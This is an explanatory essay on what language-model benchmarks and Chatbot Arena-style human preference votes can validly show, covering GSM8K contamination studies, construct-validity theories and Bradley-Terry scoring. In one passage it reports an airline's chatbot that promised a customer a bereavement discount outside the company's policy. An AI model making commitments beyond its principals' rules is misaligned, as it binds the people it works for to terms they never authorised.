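# Why no single benchmark can certify a general capability, and whether averaged human ratings do better

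## Benchmarks, human ratings and the question of validity

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue text, so when it is given a question, it produces an answer. Developers release new models every few weeks, and anyone who has to choose between them or judge how fast the technology is advancing needs a way to compare them. The two main methods are benchmarks and human-preference scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks given to every model, together with a rule for scoring the answers. For human-preference scores, people read answers from different models and indicate which they like better, and a statistical procedure turns many of these choices into one number per model.

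People easily go from "this model answered 95% of these questions correctly" to "this model can reason", and even more easily from "people voted for this model most often" to "this is the best model". Whether such an inference is justified is a question of validity. Psychologists were asking that question about tests of people long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

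### The parts of a benchmark

GSM8K, a 2021 collection of grade-school mathematics problems, shows how a benchmark works. In a problem of this kind, a baker might sell 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, at 3 dollars a loaf, and the model has to work out how much money she takes. The model writes out its working and finishes with a number, which a program compares with the stored answer, 54. The model's score is the share of problems on which the two numbers match.

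Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate three parts of this arrangement in *Measuring what Matters*, a review of 445 language-model benchmarks. The phenomenon, which is what the designers want to know about, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is answering grade-school word problems in a few words. The metric, the rule that turns answers into a number, is exact match. Designers start with the phenomenon, then choose a task to represent it and a metric to score the answers. Anyone who makes a claim about the model has to reason in the other direction, from the score to performance on the task and from there to the phenomenon, and either inference can be wrong.

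A benchmark's task may only partly match the phenomenon it is meant to measure. Math word problems require several steps of reasoning, but they also require reading English and knowing how shops work, and they leave out geometry and proof. The metric can also be a poor measure of performance on the task. Exact match gives a model full credit for a correct final number even if the argument is muddled, and no credit for a sound argument with a slip in the last line. The program that extracts the answer may also make mistakes. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a particular output format, so a low score can partly reflect trouble with the format.

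Exact match is the most common metric, and 81.3% of the reviewed benchmarks use it for at least some of their scoring. In 17.1%, at least some of the scoring relies on a model judge, a second language model that grades the answers in place of a person. Human ratings are already a metric in some ordinary benchmarks, with 13.0% using them.

### Validity and reliability

Nobody can observe reasoning ability directly, so examiners have to infer it from answers. Psychologists call a hidden trait that a test is meant to measure a construct, and they call the degree to which a score is evidence about that trait construct validity. Validity depends on the claim the score is used to support, so the same score can have high validity for one claim and little for another. A high score on GSM8K is decent evidence that a model can solve school math word problems, weaker evidence about its mathematical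 reasoning, and weaker still about its reasoning in general.

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result, whether or not it measures the right thing. For example, measuring a person's head with a tape measure gives nearly the same figure on different days and with different examiners. The measurement is very reliable and useful for fitting hats, but it is close to worthless as a test of intelligence.

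A score that varies widely from one attempt to the next is also poor evidence of anything. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and they are sensitive to small changes in how a question is phrased, so a second run of the same test can give a different result. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Human judgments vary too. For a random sample of 46 papers, two of the review's experts independently read each paper, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. This agreement was only moderate even though the experts worked from a shared list of questions, so the review's percentages are best read as approximate.

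Reliability is fairly easy to check by running the test again, but validity takes argument and outside evidence. The evidence practical people care about most is predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts performance outside the test. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics examination that students sit without calculators, so its setters pick numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's mark on those problems would not predict how it does with larger numbers, however careful the marking.

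Three further terms describe how a benchmark can lose validity after publication. Contamination means that test questions or their answers appear in a model's training text. A model that has memorised the answers will get the same excellent score every time, so the results are consistent but don't measure the intended capability. Saturation means that the leading models all score close to the maximum, so the test no longer separates them. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target.

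### How people rate answers

Contamination was one reason researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere gave for asking the public to judge language models. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts tests of these models by whether the questions are fixed or new, and by whether scoring relies on known correct answers or on preference. GSM8K and a weekly programming contest both have known answers, but GSM8K's questions are fixed while the contest's are new each week. Many requests people make of a chatbot, such as a letter of condolence or a plan for a week in Portugal, have no stored answer to compare with, so somebody has to judge the response.

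A rating scale, on which a person scores one answer at a time, is the obvious way to collect judgements, but one person's 5 out of 7 is another's 3, and the same person's 5 may drift. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that an absolute score depends on a standard the rater holds in mind, whereas a comparison depends only on the difference between two things in view. The paper cites an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply over the years without a matching rise in the quality of the work.

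Pairwise choice, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, is popular because it is easier than scoring each answer separately. But it provides less information, because a vote for answer A over answer B doesn't show whether A was excellent or just less bad. Some designs fall between the two methods. In an evaluation tool from the chip company NVIDIA, for example, annotators choose among five options, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other, and can also mark both as bad or skip the pair.

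Researchers must also choose whom to ask. They can hire crowdworkers, who are paid for small tasks through marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or specialists, who cost more. In either case, the researchers can set the questions, write instructions and check the work. They can also open a website to volunteers, who bring their own questions and apply their own standards. These approaches can produce crowds of very different sizes. By Chiang and colleagues' count, a preference dataset from the AI company Anthropic held 338,704 conversations from 143 people. By January 2024, their own site had collected 243,329 conversations from 90,051 people.

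### How an Arena vote works

That site opened in the spring of 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project of the research organisation LMSYS. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. Its founders chose pairwise voting because they saw no way to hold so many raters to one grading rubric.

A visitor types a prompt on any subject, in any language. The site sends it to two models and shows their replies side by side, labelled only as Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation with both until they form a view, but most do not; conversations in the early data averaged 1.3 exchanges. To vote, the visitor presses a button for the better model, a third button for a tie, or a fourth that rejects both replies as bad. LMSYS added the last button on 29 April 2023, a few days after the first recorded votes. Unlike the other three, it judges both replies in absolute terms instead of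 comparing them.

The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the visitor votes, to keep reputation from influencing the judgement. Chiang and colleagues describe a filter that removes conversations containing the name of a model or its maker, since a visitor could otherwise ask a chatbot who made it. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count towards the rankings, and neither do votes in a separate mode where visitors pick the two models themselves.

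In the system that Chiang and colleagues describe, visitors can't choose which models they compare in a blind vote. The system selects closely matched pairs more often than lopsided ones, because votes on close pairs do more to resolve uncertainty in the ranking.

### From votes to scores

After some weeks of this the organisers have a long list of results, each of the form "A beat B", and no model has met every other equally often. To get a ranking they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that gives each competitor a single score and derives every probability of winning from the difference between two scores. If models A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

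P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

Chiang and colleagues write the same relationship with *e* in place of 10 and without the 400. The version above uses the scale of Elo ratings in chess, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

If model A has 1,300 points and model B has 1,200, then (b − a)/400 is −0.25, and 10 to the power −0.25 is about 0.562. A should therefore win about 1/1.562, or 64%, of the votes in which the voter picked a winner. With a lead of only 50 points, A's share would be about 57%.

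| Lead in points | Expected share of decided votes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

Leads that look large on a leaderboard can thus be modest in use. *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) presented the site's first ranking after a week of voting. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna-13b, came first with 1,169 points, and Koala-13b came second with 1,082. A gap of 87 points corresponds to winning about 62 votes in 100. Third place was another 17 points down, a gap that corresponds to winning barely more than half the votes.

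The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would change no prediction, so a score of 1,300 is meaningless without the other models' scores. A GSM8K score, by contrast, at least gives the share of problems solved. The formula also predicts results for pairs of models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their decided votes. This makes it possible to rank hundreds of models from incomplete comparisons, but it assumes that one number per model is enough, and real votes can violate that assumption.

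Fitting the Bradley-Terry model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The first leaderboard used Elo ratings instead. Chess officials update these after each game, which suits players who improve or decline. A fixed version of a language model does not change, and Chiang and colleagues report switching to Bradley-Terry scores because they are better for statistical estimation. They weight each vote to correct for how often the site drew that pair of models, so that frequently sampled pairs do not dominate. Arena has since released its ranking code for anyone to use.

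Each score comes with a confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is given the number of votes. Chiang and colleagues use these intervals to rank the models. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so two models with overlapping intervals can share a rank. More votes narrow the intervals and so improve reliability, but they do not establish whether the scores are valid evidence of quality.

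### The size of Arena

Arena began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and is now a large business. In April 2025 it had counted just over 3 million votes. In June 2026 it reported more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. By the spring of 2026 it was publishing leaderboards in ten arenas, covering hundreds of models. The categories now include text, images, video and web development.

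Voting is free, and Arena earns its income by selling evaluations, a service it launched in September 2025 for businesses and for the laboratories that build the models. By June 2026 annualised revenue had reached 100 million dollars. In *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena's chief executive acknowledges that this revenue depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring subscription income. In October 2026 the company raised 200 million dollars at a valuation of 3.1 billion (HedgeCo.Net, *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026), up from 1.7 billion in January.

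Companies consult Arena's leaderboard when deciding which model to buy, and developers use its votes to test unreleased models on the public under codenames. So Arena's paying customers include laboratories whose models it ranks.

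## Why one benchmark score does not establish a general capability

A well-known argument against inferring general ability from a benchmark takes its title from a 1974 Sesame Street children's book. In the book, the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through rooms in no obvious order, including a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, until he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

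In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argue that AI researchers had been treating limited collections of tasks and data as tests of general ability. They criticise ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language tests whose designers offered them as measures of general language understanding. They do not object to benchmarks for specific tasks. Shared tests helped researchers improve speech recognition and machine translation, where people can define the task and collect a fair sample of it. But nobody can list all the tasks that require understanding, so the designers of a "general" benchmark cannot sample them fairly and end up using the tasks they have to hand. The data also come from particular people and places, which a single published score does not show. Once a benchmark has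 a reputation for measuring general progress, researchers steer their work towards it and others cite it to justify uses that nobody tested.

Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks in a stated setting. They also recommend audits, close analysis of errors, test suites in which each group of items tests one named behaviour, and ablation, in which researchers remove a component of a system to see what it contributed.

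They were writing a year before ChatGPT, about systems that were usually trained on examples from a benchmark before being tested on it. Present-day language models are usually tested without that training. Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, report that many researchers therefore treat a good score as stronger evidence of general ability than it used to be. To judge whether those researchers are right, suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K, the benchmark of school mathematics problems, and someone concludes that it can reason. The conclusion needs four inferences: from the model's answers to its score, from these problems to all problems like them, from the problems to the ability to reason, and from that ability to other tasks.

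### From the answers to the score

The program that marks GSM8K compares numbers, so it marks a correct answer wrong when the answer key is wrong. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such mistakes in fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models and then read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. In a random sample of 300 GSM8K problems, they discarded 26 as badly written and corrected the key for one more. One discarded problem changes the number of cattle stalls from ten to twenty halfway through. The 27 faulty problems make up 9% of the sample, although the paper's text gives 5% for GSM8K. Either figure is a minimum, because the method misses any faulty question where every model's answer matches the key.

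A model that scores 95% on those 300 problems has missed 15, and 27 of the problems are faulty. Its accuracy on the other 273 could be anywhere from 94.5%, if none of its misses fell on faulty problems, to 100%, if all of them did. Developers had tended to attribute the remaining misses to noise, and some stopped reporting GSM8K because they considered it finished. Vendrow and colleagues found that some of the misses were genuine failures. On most of their cleaned benchmarks, no model as of January 2025 answered every question correctly.

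Marking software also introduces errors. A widely used program from the research group EleutherAI takes the last number in a response as the answer, but its default length limit cut some models off before they finished their working. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) therefore raised the limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (word fragments) in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

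The wording of the instructions can matter even more. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results with those of HELM, a Stanford project that runs many benchmarks under one procedure. On ten shared benchmarks the two sets of results agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means an identical order. On four others the average correlation was 0.25. Those four require a model to write its answer in an exact form, and HELM had shown the models worked examples first, while Desai and colleagues had not. The comparison is crude because the two projects had only three models in common, but it shows how much a score can depend on the set-up.

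### From these problems to all such problems

Even if every answer were graded without error, the score would describe only the problems in the set. To generalize from it, we must assume the model would do about as well on other school word problems, and contamination undermines that assumption. GSM8K has been public since 2021, so its problems may have entered training data. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, call contamination "basically inevitable" even when no developer cheats, because training datasets have grown too large to clean thoroughly.

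A model's entire benchmark score can come from memorising the test problems. In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on easy problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. It regularly solved problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues recount this case in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) and add that developers seldom disclose the problem, with the overlap between training and test data reported for only 9 of 30 models examined in 2024.

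Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, measured the effect on GSM8K by commissioning a new set of similar problems. Human writers, with no help from language models, each saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed a given number of steps. Other people then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. The 1,205 problems that passed further checks became GSM1k. To test whether the two sets were alike, the team paid people to pick out the one new problem from a group of five. They succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. In fifteen minutes, volunteers from the company's pool of annotators solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set seemed no harder.

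Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K problems word for word also tended to drop more, but this accounted for only about a third of the variation in rank. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dropped little or not at all.

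Contamination inflated the weaker models' scores but explains only part of them. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems and still solved more than half of them. The leading models may have avoided a similar drop because their developers cleaned the training data better, or because the models had learned the skill so well that having seen the test made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone.

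A gap in scores between old and new problems does not prove memorisation. *Excess Separability* (2026) lists other explanations that would fit the gap equally well: the matching may be imperfect, GSM1k may be harder in some unmatched respect, or models may have adapted to GSM8K's usual wording. The trials with people make it less likely that GSM1k is harder, but problems that are no harder for people can still be harder for a language model.

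Number size is one such difference, and it complicates the best-known attempt to show that language models cannot reason. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested did worse on the resulting 5,000 variants. Changing the numbers hurt more than changing the names, and adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered every model's score. They took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns rather than genuinely reasoning.

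In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran the comparison between originals and variants for 20 of those models, using statistics that account for differences in problem difficulty. Only 8 showed a statistically significant change. With just 100 originals, one answer changes a model's score by a percentage point, so chance can easily produce a modest drop. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for that removed the significance in half of the remaining cases. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the irrelevant clauses, and all their models were small and are now old, so their results do not refute all of the original claim. They do show that someone who concludes from one test that models cannot reason has to defend the same inferences as someone who concludes that they can.

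### From the problems to the ability

Even if the model would solve 95% of all problems like those in GSM8K, whether it has mathematical reasoning ability depends partly on how much of that ability the problems cover. *Mathfish* (2024) used an automatic method to match GSM8K problems to the skills and concepts in a school curriculum. It found mostly arithmetic and incomplete coverage of grade-school mathematics, though a few problems went as far as eighth-grade linear equations. The matching was noisy, but the finding is consistent with the instructions for the problems, which call for basic arithmetic.

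A model can also produce right answers without having the ability being tested. Saxon and colleagues point out that a studious scholar and an answer key would both score 100% on an exam. Eriksson and colleagues describe a program that appeared to be very good at finding collapsed lungs in X-ray images, but had instead learned to recognise the chest drain that doctors insert to treat the condition. When researchers removed the images with drains, its performance fell by more than 20%.

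A test can also measure something other than what its name suggests. In one item from BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asked who is strong. The correct response is that the question has no answer. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that merely reasons badly. Desai and colleagues ranked 53 models by BBQ accuracy and found that the ranking resembled those from reasoning benchmarks more than those from other bias benchmarks. Yet companies releasing a model often report BBQ accuracy as their only measure of bias.

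Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret, because a single percentage doesn't distinguish between different kinds of failure. When Długosz and colleagues had Phi-2 write a short program and used a computer to run the calculations, its drop on the altered GSM8K problems disappeared, which suggests a weakness in arithmetic. Gemma-2b improved when the instructions made it list the known quantities before solving the problem, so it may have been mismatching numbers and quantities. Meta's Llama-3-8B often returned nothing when it had to use an unfamiliar layout. These explanations are inferred from behaviour, and nobody checked them against the models' internal workings.

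GSM8K's creators acknowledged part of this problem when they attributed the difficulty of their questions to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. They also gave their own model a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not obscure its reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers go further by rating how much each question draws on each skill, and by accepting an unevaluated formula as an answer so that arithmetic does not affect any model's score.

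### From the ability to other tasks

When people hear that someone reasons well, they expect that person to handle both legal arguments and arithmetic, and to have a decent memory. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, warns that they will expect the same of a model when its developer says it can reason. For humans, this expectation rests on a long record of tests in which these abilities are correlated, but a language model might combine them differently. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that some models score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the ability to hold and use information during a task.

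Animals can also do well on one test without being capable in general. Saxon and colleagues describe the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish. In one laboratory test, the wrasse had to eat from two food sources in the right order, because one was less dependable. It learned the best order faster than capuchins, chimpanzees, orangutans and one researcher's four-year-old daughter. The wrasse evolved to make such choices, because visiting fish swim away while regular ones wait, so its success is little evidence of what else it can do.

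The same paper gives the example of a chatbot on Air Canada's website that promised a customer a bereavement discount the airline's policy did not allow. The airline had to honour it. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which had excellent results on a wide range of benchmarks. They doubt that any general benchmark would have predicted the error, whether it is described as a failure to follow rules or a failure of common sense. A single incident cannot show how often benchmark scores mislead, and finding that out requires measuring how models perform at real work.

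### Three accounts of construct validity

Psychologists have disagreed for decades about what it takes to connect a test score to a hidden ability. Freiesleben compares three of their answers and considers how each would apply to language models.

The causal account, which Denny Borsboom and colleagues published in 2004, requires that the attribute being measured exist and that differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury. For a reasoning benchmark to meet them, researchers would have to identify a reasoning ability inside the model and show that it produces the scores. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow things such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge, but Freiesleben sees no comparable evidence for reasoning. He considers the account too demanding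 for now, because under it people could not talk about capabilities that they find useful for predicting what a model will do.

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane developed the inferential account, in which validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score. A benchmark designer would have to state the claim, spell out the assumptions that lead from the score to the claim, and support each assumption with evidence. The four inferences from a GSM8K score form an argument of this kind. The approach suits practical decisions because a publisher of school exercises and a hospital could need different evidence about the same model. Freiesleben objects that the account gives little help in saying what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about a theoretical construct usually need a supporting theory.

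Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the nomological account in 1955, and it is the one Freiesleben prefers. They held that a construct gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Reasoning is whatever shows itself in sequence puzzles, syllogisms and planning, goes along with working memory, and is largely separate from emotional intelligence. Freiesleben turns this into four steps:

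1. Set out the network before writing any test. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely accepted map of human mental abilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each narrow task in the network, and check that independently built benchmarks for the same task agree.
3. Combine the task scores into a score for reasoning, and test many models to see whether it correlates with the other abilities as the network predicts.
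4. Where the data and the network conflict, revise one or the other.

The last step is the hardest, because a failed prediction does not show whether the test or the theory is wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still a young craft. He concedes that the network may also need changing, since the theory describes people and a language model's abilities may be related differently. Borsboom raises a more basic objection, that no pattern of correlations, however strong, shows that the capability exists. Freiesleben replies that if the capability does exist, it should cause such correlations, so checking for them is a necessary test, though not a sufficient one.

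Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as closely with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The scores therefore do not support the distinction implied by labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge".

A GSM8K score alone does not satisfy any of the three accounts. The causal account requires evidence from inside the model, the inferential account requires support for each inference, and the nomological account requires scores on many other tests.

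### Combining many benchmarks

Saxon and colleagues argue that benchmarks cannot characterise broad capabilities "even when aggregated". They consider HELM, which sorts existing benchmarks into scenarios such as news and reports a separate score for each. They accept that many of these scores may be valid for their own tasks. But each score covers a tiny part of all possible tasks, and adding scores for more tasks does not show how a model would do on the rest.

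Bean and colleagues are more hopeful, holding that a variety of precisely defined benchmarks gives researchers better support for broader claims. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents a statistical method for extracting general capabilities from the scores of 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The disagreement with Saxon and colleagues is narrower than it looks. They have a good case against combining whatever benchmarks happen to exist, but their argument has less force against a set chosen to test a stated theory, where a bad result on one benchmark could show the theory to be wrong.

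### What reviews of published benchmarks found

Bean and colleagues counted how often benchmark designers deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers published from 2018 to 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened out clearly unsuitable papers and left 522, which the team divided among 29 expert reviewers. The reviewers kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. They answered the same list of questions about each paper.

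In 78.2% of the papers, the designers defined what they wanted to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term, like "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. So only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 17.1% had any items chosen at random from a defined pool, while 12.3% consisted entirely of items from datasets that were easy to get.

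Of the papers, 53.4% offered some evidence or argument that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did. About a third compared it with other benchmarks that measure something similar, and slightly fewer compared it with a more realistic setting. A paper without such evidence may still describe a good benchmark, but its readers have to work out for themselves whether the benchmark measures what it claims to. The percentages are approximate, partly because one person did the main reading of most papers. Bean and colleagues covered only conference papers, so they left out benchmarks in specialist journals and those that companies publish without peer review.

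Eriksson and colleagues, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject was the shortcomings of benchmarks, more than half of them from 2023 or later. They sorted the criticisms into nine groups, including weak construct validity, poor documentation, commercial pressure and gaming. One study they cite examined 24 language-model benchmarks and found that only four supplied the scripts needed to reproduce their results. Another compared the available clinical benchmarks with what medical staff wanted, and found none for the tasks the staff wanted most urgently.

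Eriksson and colleagues chose papers that criticize benchmarks, so their review shows which faults researchers have found but not how common those faults are. Speaking for themselves and not for the European Commission, they want regulators to examine benchmarks as strictly as the models being tested. This matters for policy because, under the EU's AI Act, benchmarks help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

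A more recent review, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), covers 373 studies published from 2018 to 2026. It analyzes 60 widely used benchmarks and finds high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Such saturation was only somewhat more common among benchmarks more than five years old (54.5%) than among those less than two years old (42.9%), so replacing old tests with new ones helps only briefly. Ulurmak and Kurban argue that small differences between top scores mean little, but they do not conclude that saturated benchmarks are invalid. They argue that benchmark scores in general remain useful evidence for people who know how the scores were produced.

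### What a score can support

The critics' case is strongest against broad claims. Bean and colleagues examined GSM8K point by point and judged it generally valid as a measure of grade-school math performance. Their main reservation about interpretation was about moving from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". Someone who claims only that a model can solve school word problems needs just the first two of the four inferences, and can check the second directly with fresh problems such as those in GSM1k.

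Ranking models can require even less evidence. If faulty questions and awkward formats lower every model's score by about the same amount, the ranking stays largely the same. Saxon and colleagues accept that a score on one benchmark often predicts scores on similar test sets, so reliably that researchers treat an exception as a sign of contamination. But a ranking can be wrong when an error affects some models more than others. Some models scored 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K and others scored no lower, so a 5-point lead on GSM8K could have disappeared or reversed on new problems. A ranking is most reliable when the gaps are large and the developers had no special reason to train for the test.

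Many buyers do not need to know whether a model has a general capability. An airline that wants a customer-service chatbot, for example, does not need to know whether the model can reason. Saxon and colleagues propose that the airline write down the rules the chatbot must follow, such as never promising a discount outside the policy. A second language model could then play a long series of difficult customers, from a child playing a prank to a panicked, stranded traveller, and a program could check each reply against the rules. The test would produce new conversations every time, which would make memorisation much harder, and the airline could see from each failure which rule the chatbot had broken.

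## Why an average of human ratings is also a metric

A program can check whether an airline's chatbot has promised a forbidden discount, but somebody has to read the reply to judge whether the chatbot spoke kindly to a customer who had just lost a parent. Because of cases like this, many researchers treat human ratings as the standard that benchmarks should match. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), for example, collected 776 ratings of seven voice models and used the resulting ranking as its "gold standard" for choosing benchmark questions. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) names four popular automatic benchmarks whose designers defended them by reporting a high correlation with Arena. But if the ratings are themselves a measurement, a high correlation shows only that two measurements agree.

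### The case for asking people

Arena's founders asked the public for ratings because they had no answer key and contamination was a risk. Chiang and colleagues found that visitors' questions were varied. An automatic method sorted them into 600 topics, the largest of which held only 1% of the questions.

Suppose a woman asks for a toast for her sister's wedding, reads two drafts and prefers the second. Unless she has misread something, it is hard to see what else could make the first draft better for her. Her preference is part of what "better" means here, so a test that ignored it would be less valid, however neatly it was scored.

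This defence depends on voters reading with some care, and Chiang and colleagues checked whether they did. They gave graduate students at Berkeley 160 random contests between GPT-4-Turbo and a weaker model, either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. These experts did not know which model had written which answer. They checked the facts with a search engine, spent three to five minutes on each contest, and then stated their preference.

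| Who agreed with whom | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and first expert | 72.8% | 73.8% |
| Voters and second expert | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| First and second expert | 89.8% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the votes were of decent quality. The experts disagreed with each other mostly over questions with no correct answer. Voters disagreed with the experts more often than the experts disagreed with each other, mostly because voters made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

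However, raw agreement can be high by chance when one model usually wins. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B 81.2% of the time, and the first expert preferred it 89.4% of the time. Two people who picked GPT-4-Turbo at those rates without reading anything would still agree in about 75% of contests (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the 72.8% observed. For the voters and the second expert on GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same calculation gives 71%, well below the observed 83.1%. Both chance figures assume there are no ties, which would lower them. Even so, the check is better evidence that voters and experts favour the same model overall than that any single vote is sound.

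The voters also saw a smaller gap than the experts did. On Arena's scale, the 81.2% win rate in the voters' decided votes corresponds to a lead of about 250 points, and the experts' 89.4% to about 370.

*VisionArena* (2024), which applies the same voting to questions about images, ran a later check on more models. Four PhD students judged five contests for every pair of models, and scores computed from their 516 judgements correlated at 0.88 with scores from the public votes. On a smaller set, leaving out ties, voters agreed with experts 72% of the time and experts agreed with one another 77% of the time.

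In both checks, however, the experts were also stating a preference. The results show that quick and careful readers mostly like the same models. They don't show whether the answers these readers like are also the most useful.

### What a vote measures

An Arena score is a metric like any other. It depends on who votes, what they ask, what the buttons say and how the organisers combine the votes. Changing any of these can change the score even if the model stays the same. A GSM8K score likewise depends on the choice of problems, the answer key and the instructions. An Arena score therefore needs evidence of validity as much as a GSM8K score does.

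*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have worked hard on how to combine the ratings used to train models when raters disagree, but have paid much less attention to whether each rating expresses a preference at all, and about what.

Suppose a shopper asks a chatbot what a $240 coat will cost with 25% off and 10% sales tax. One reply congratulates her, explains under tidy headings that 25% off and 10% on come to 15% off, and gives the price as $204. The other is just "$198". She may like the first reply better and leave the site satisfied. The second is correct, and it is more useful if she has exactly $200, because the first would make her think she can't afford the coat. Neither is much use if she wanted to learn the method. Liking, satisfaction, correctness and usefulness are four different constructs, and a voter can't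 tell from a button marked "A is better" which of them to judge.

Voters do make this kind of mistake. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 Arena contests over mathematics questions with a definite answer, using two language models to mark the replies and keeping only the contests where both markers agreed. In 23% of them, one reply was right and the other wrong, and voters picked the right one 74% of the time. Some of their errors were on problems about discounts and taxes. When both replies were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. That isn't an error if one explanation was clearer, but it means that a score in the mathematics category reflects style as well as correctness. Paid raters can miss errors too. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers gave short answers with several major factual errors almost the same scores as short correct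 ones.

Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework*, review psychological evidence that people tend to judge a statement as true when it is easy to read. They also describe an experiment in which people used two kinds of computer menu to sort items into categories. The participants preferred the menu with two levels, although they were much faster and made fewer errors with the one-level menu, so even people who report their preferences sincerely and attentively can be poor judges of what helps them.

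Asking a more precise question helps only if raters understand it the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater could score the same response identically every time and so pass a reliability check, yet their average would combine three different constructs.

Some ratings may not reflect any opinion. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the same person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. The researchers chose this case from a set of inconsistent ratings, so it is not typical. In another dataset, when a person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time. But Arena has a similar problem. Jung and colleagues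 found over 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, and voters picked a winner in 79% of those contests.

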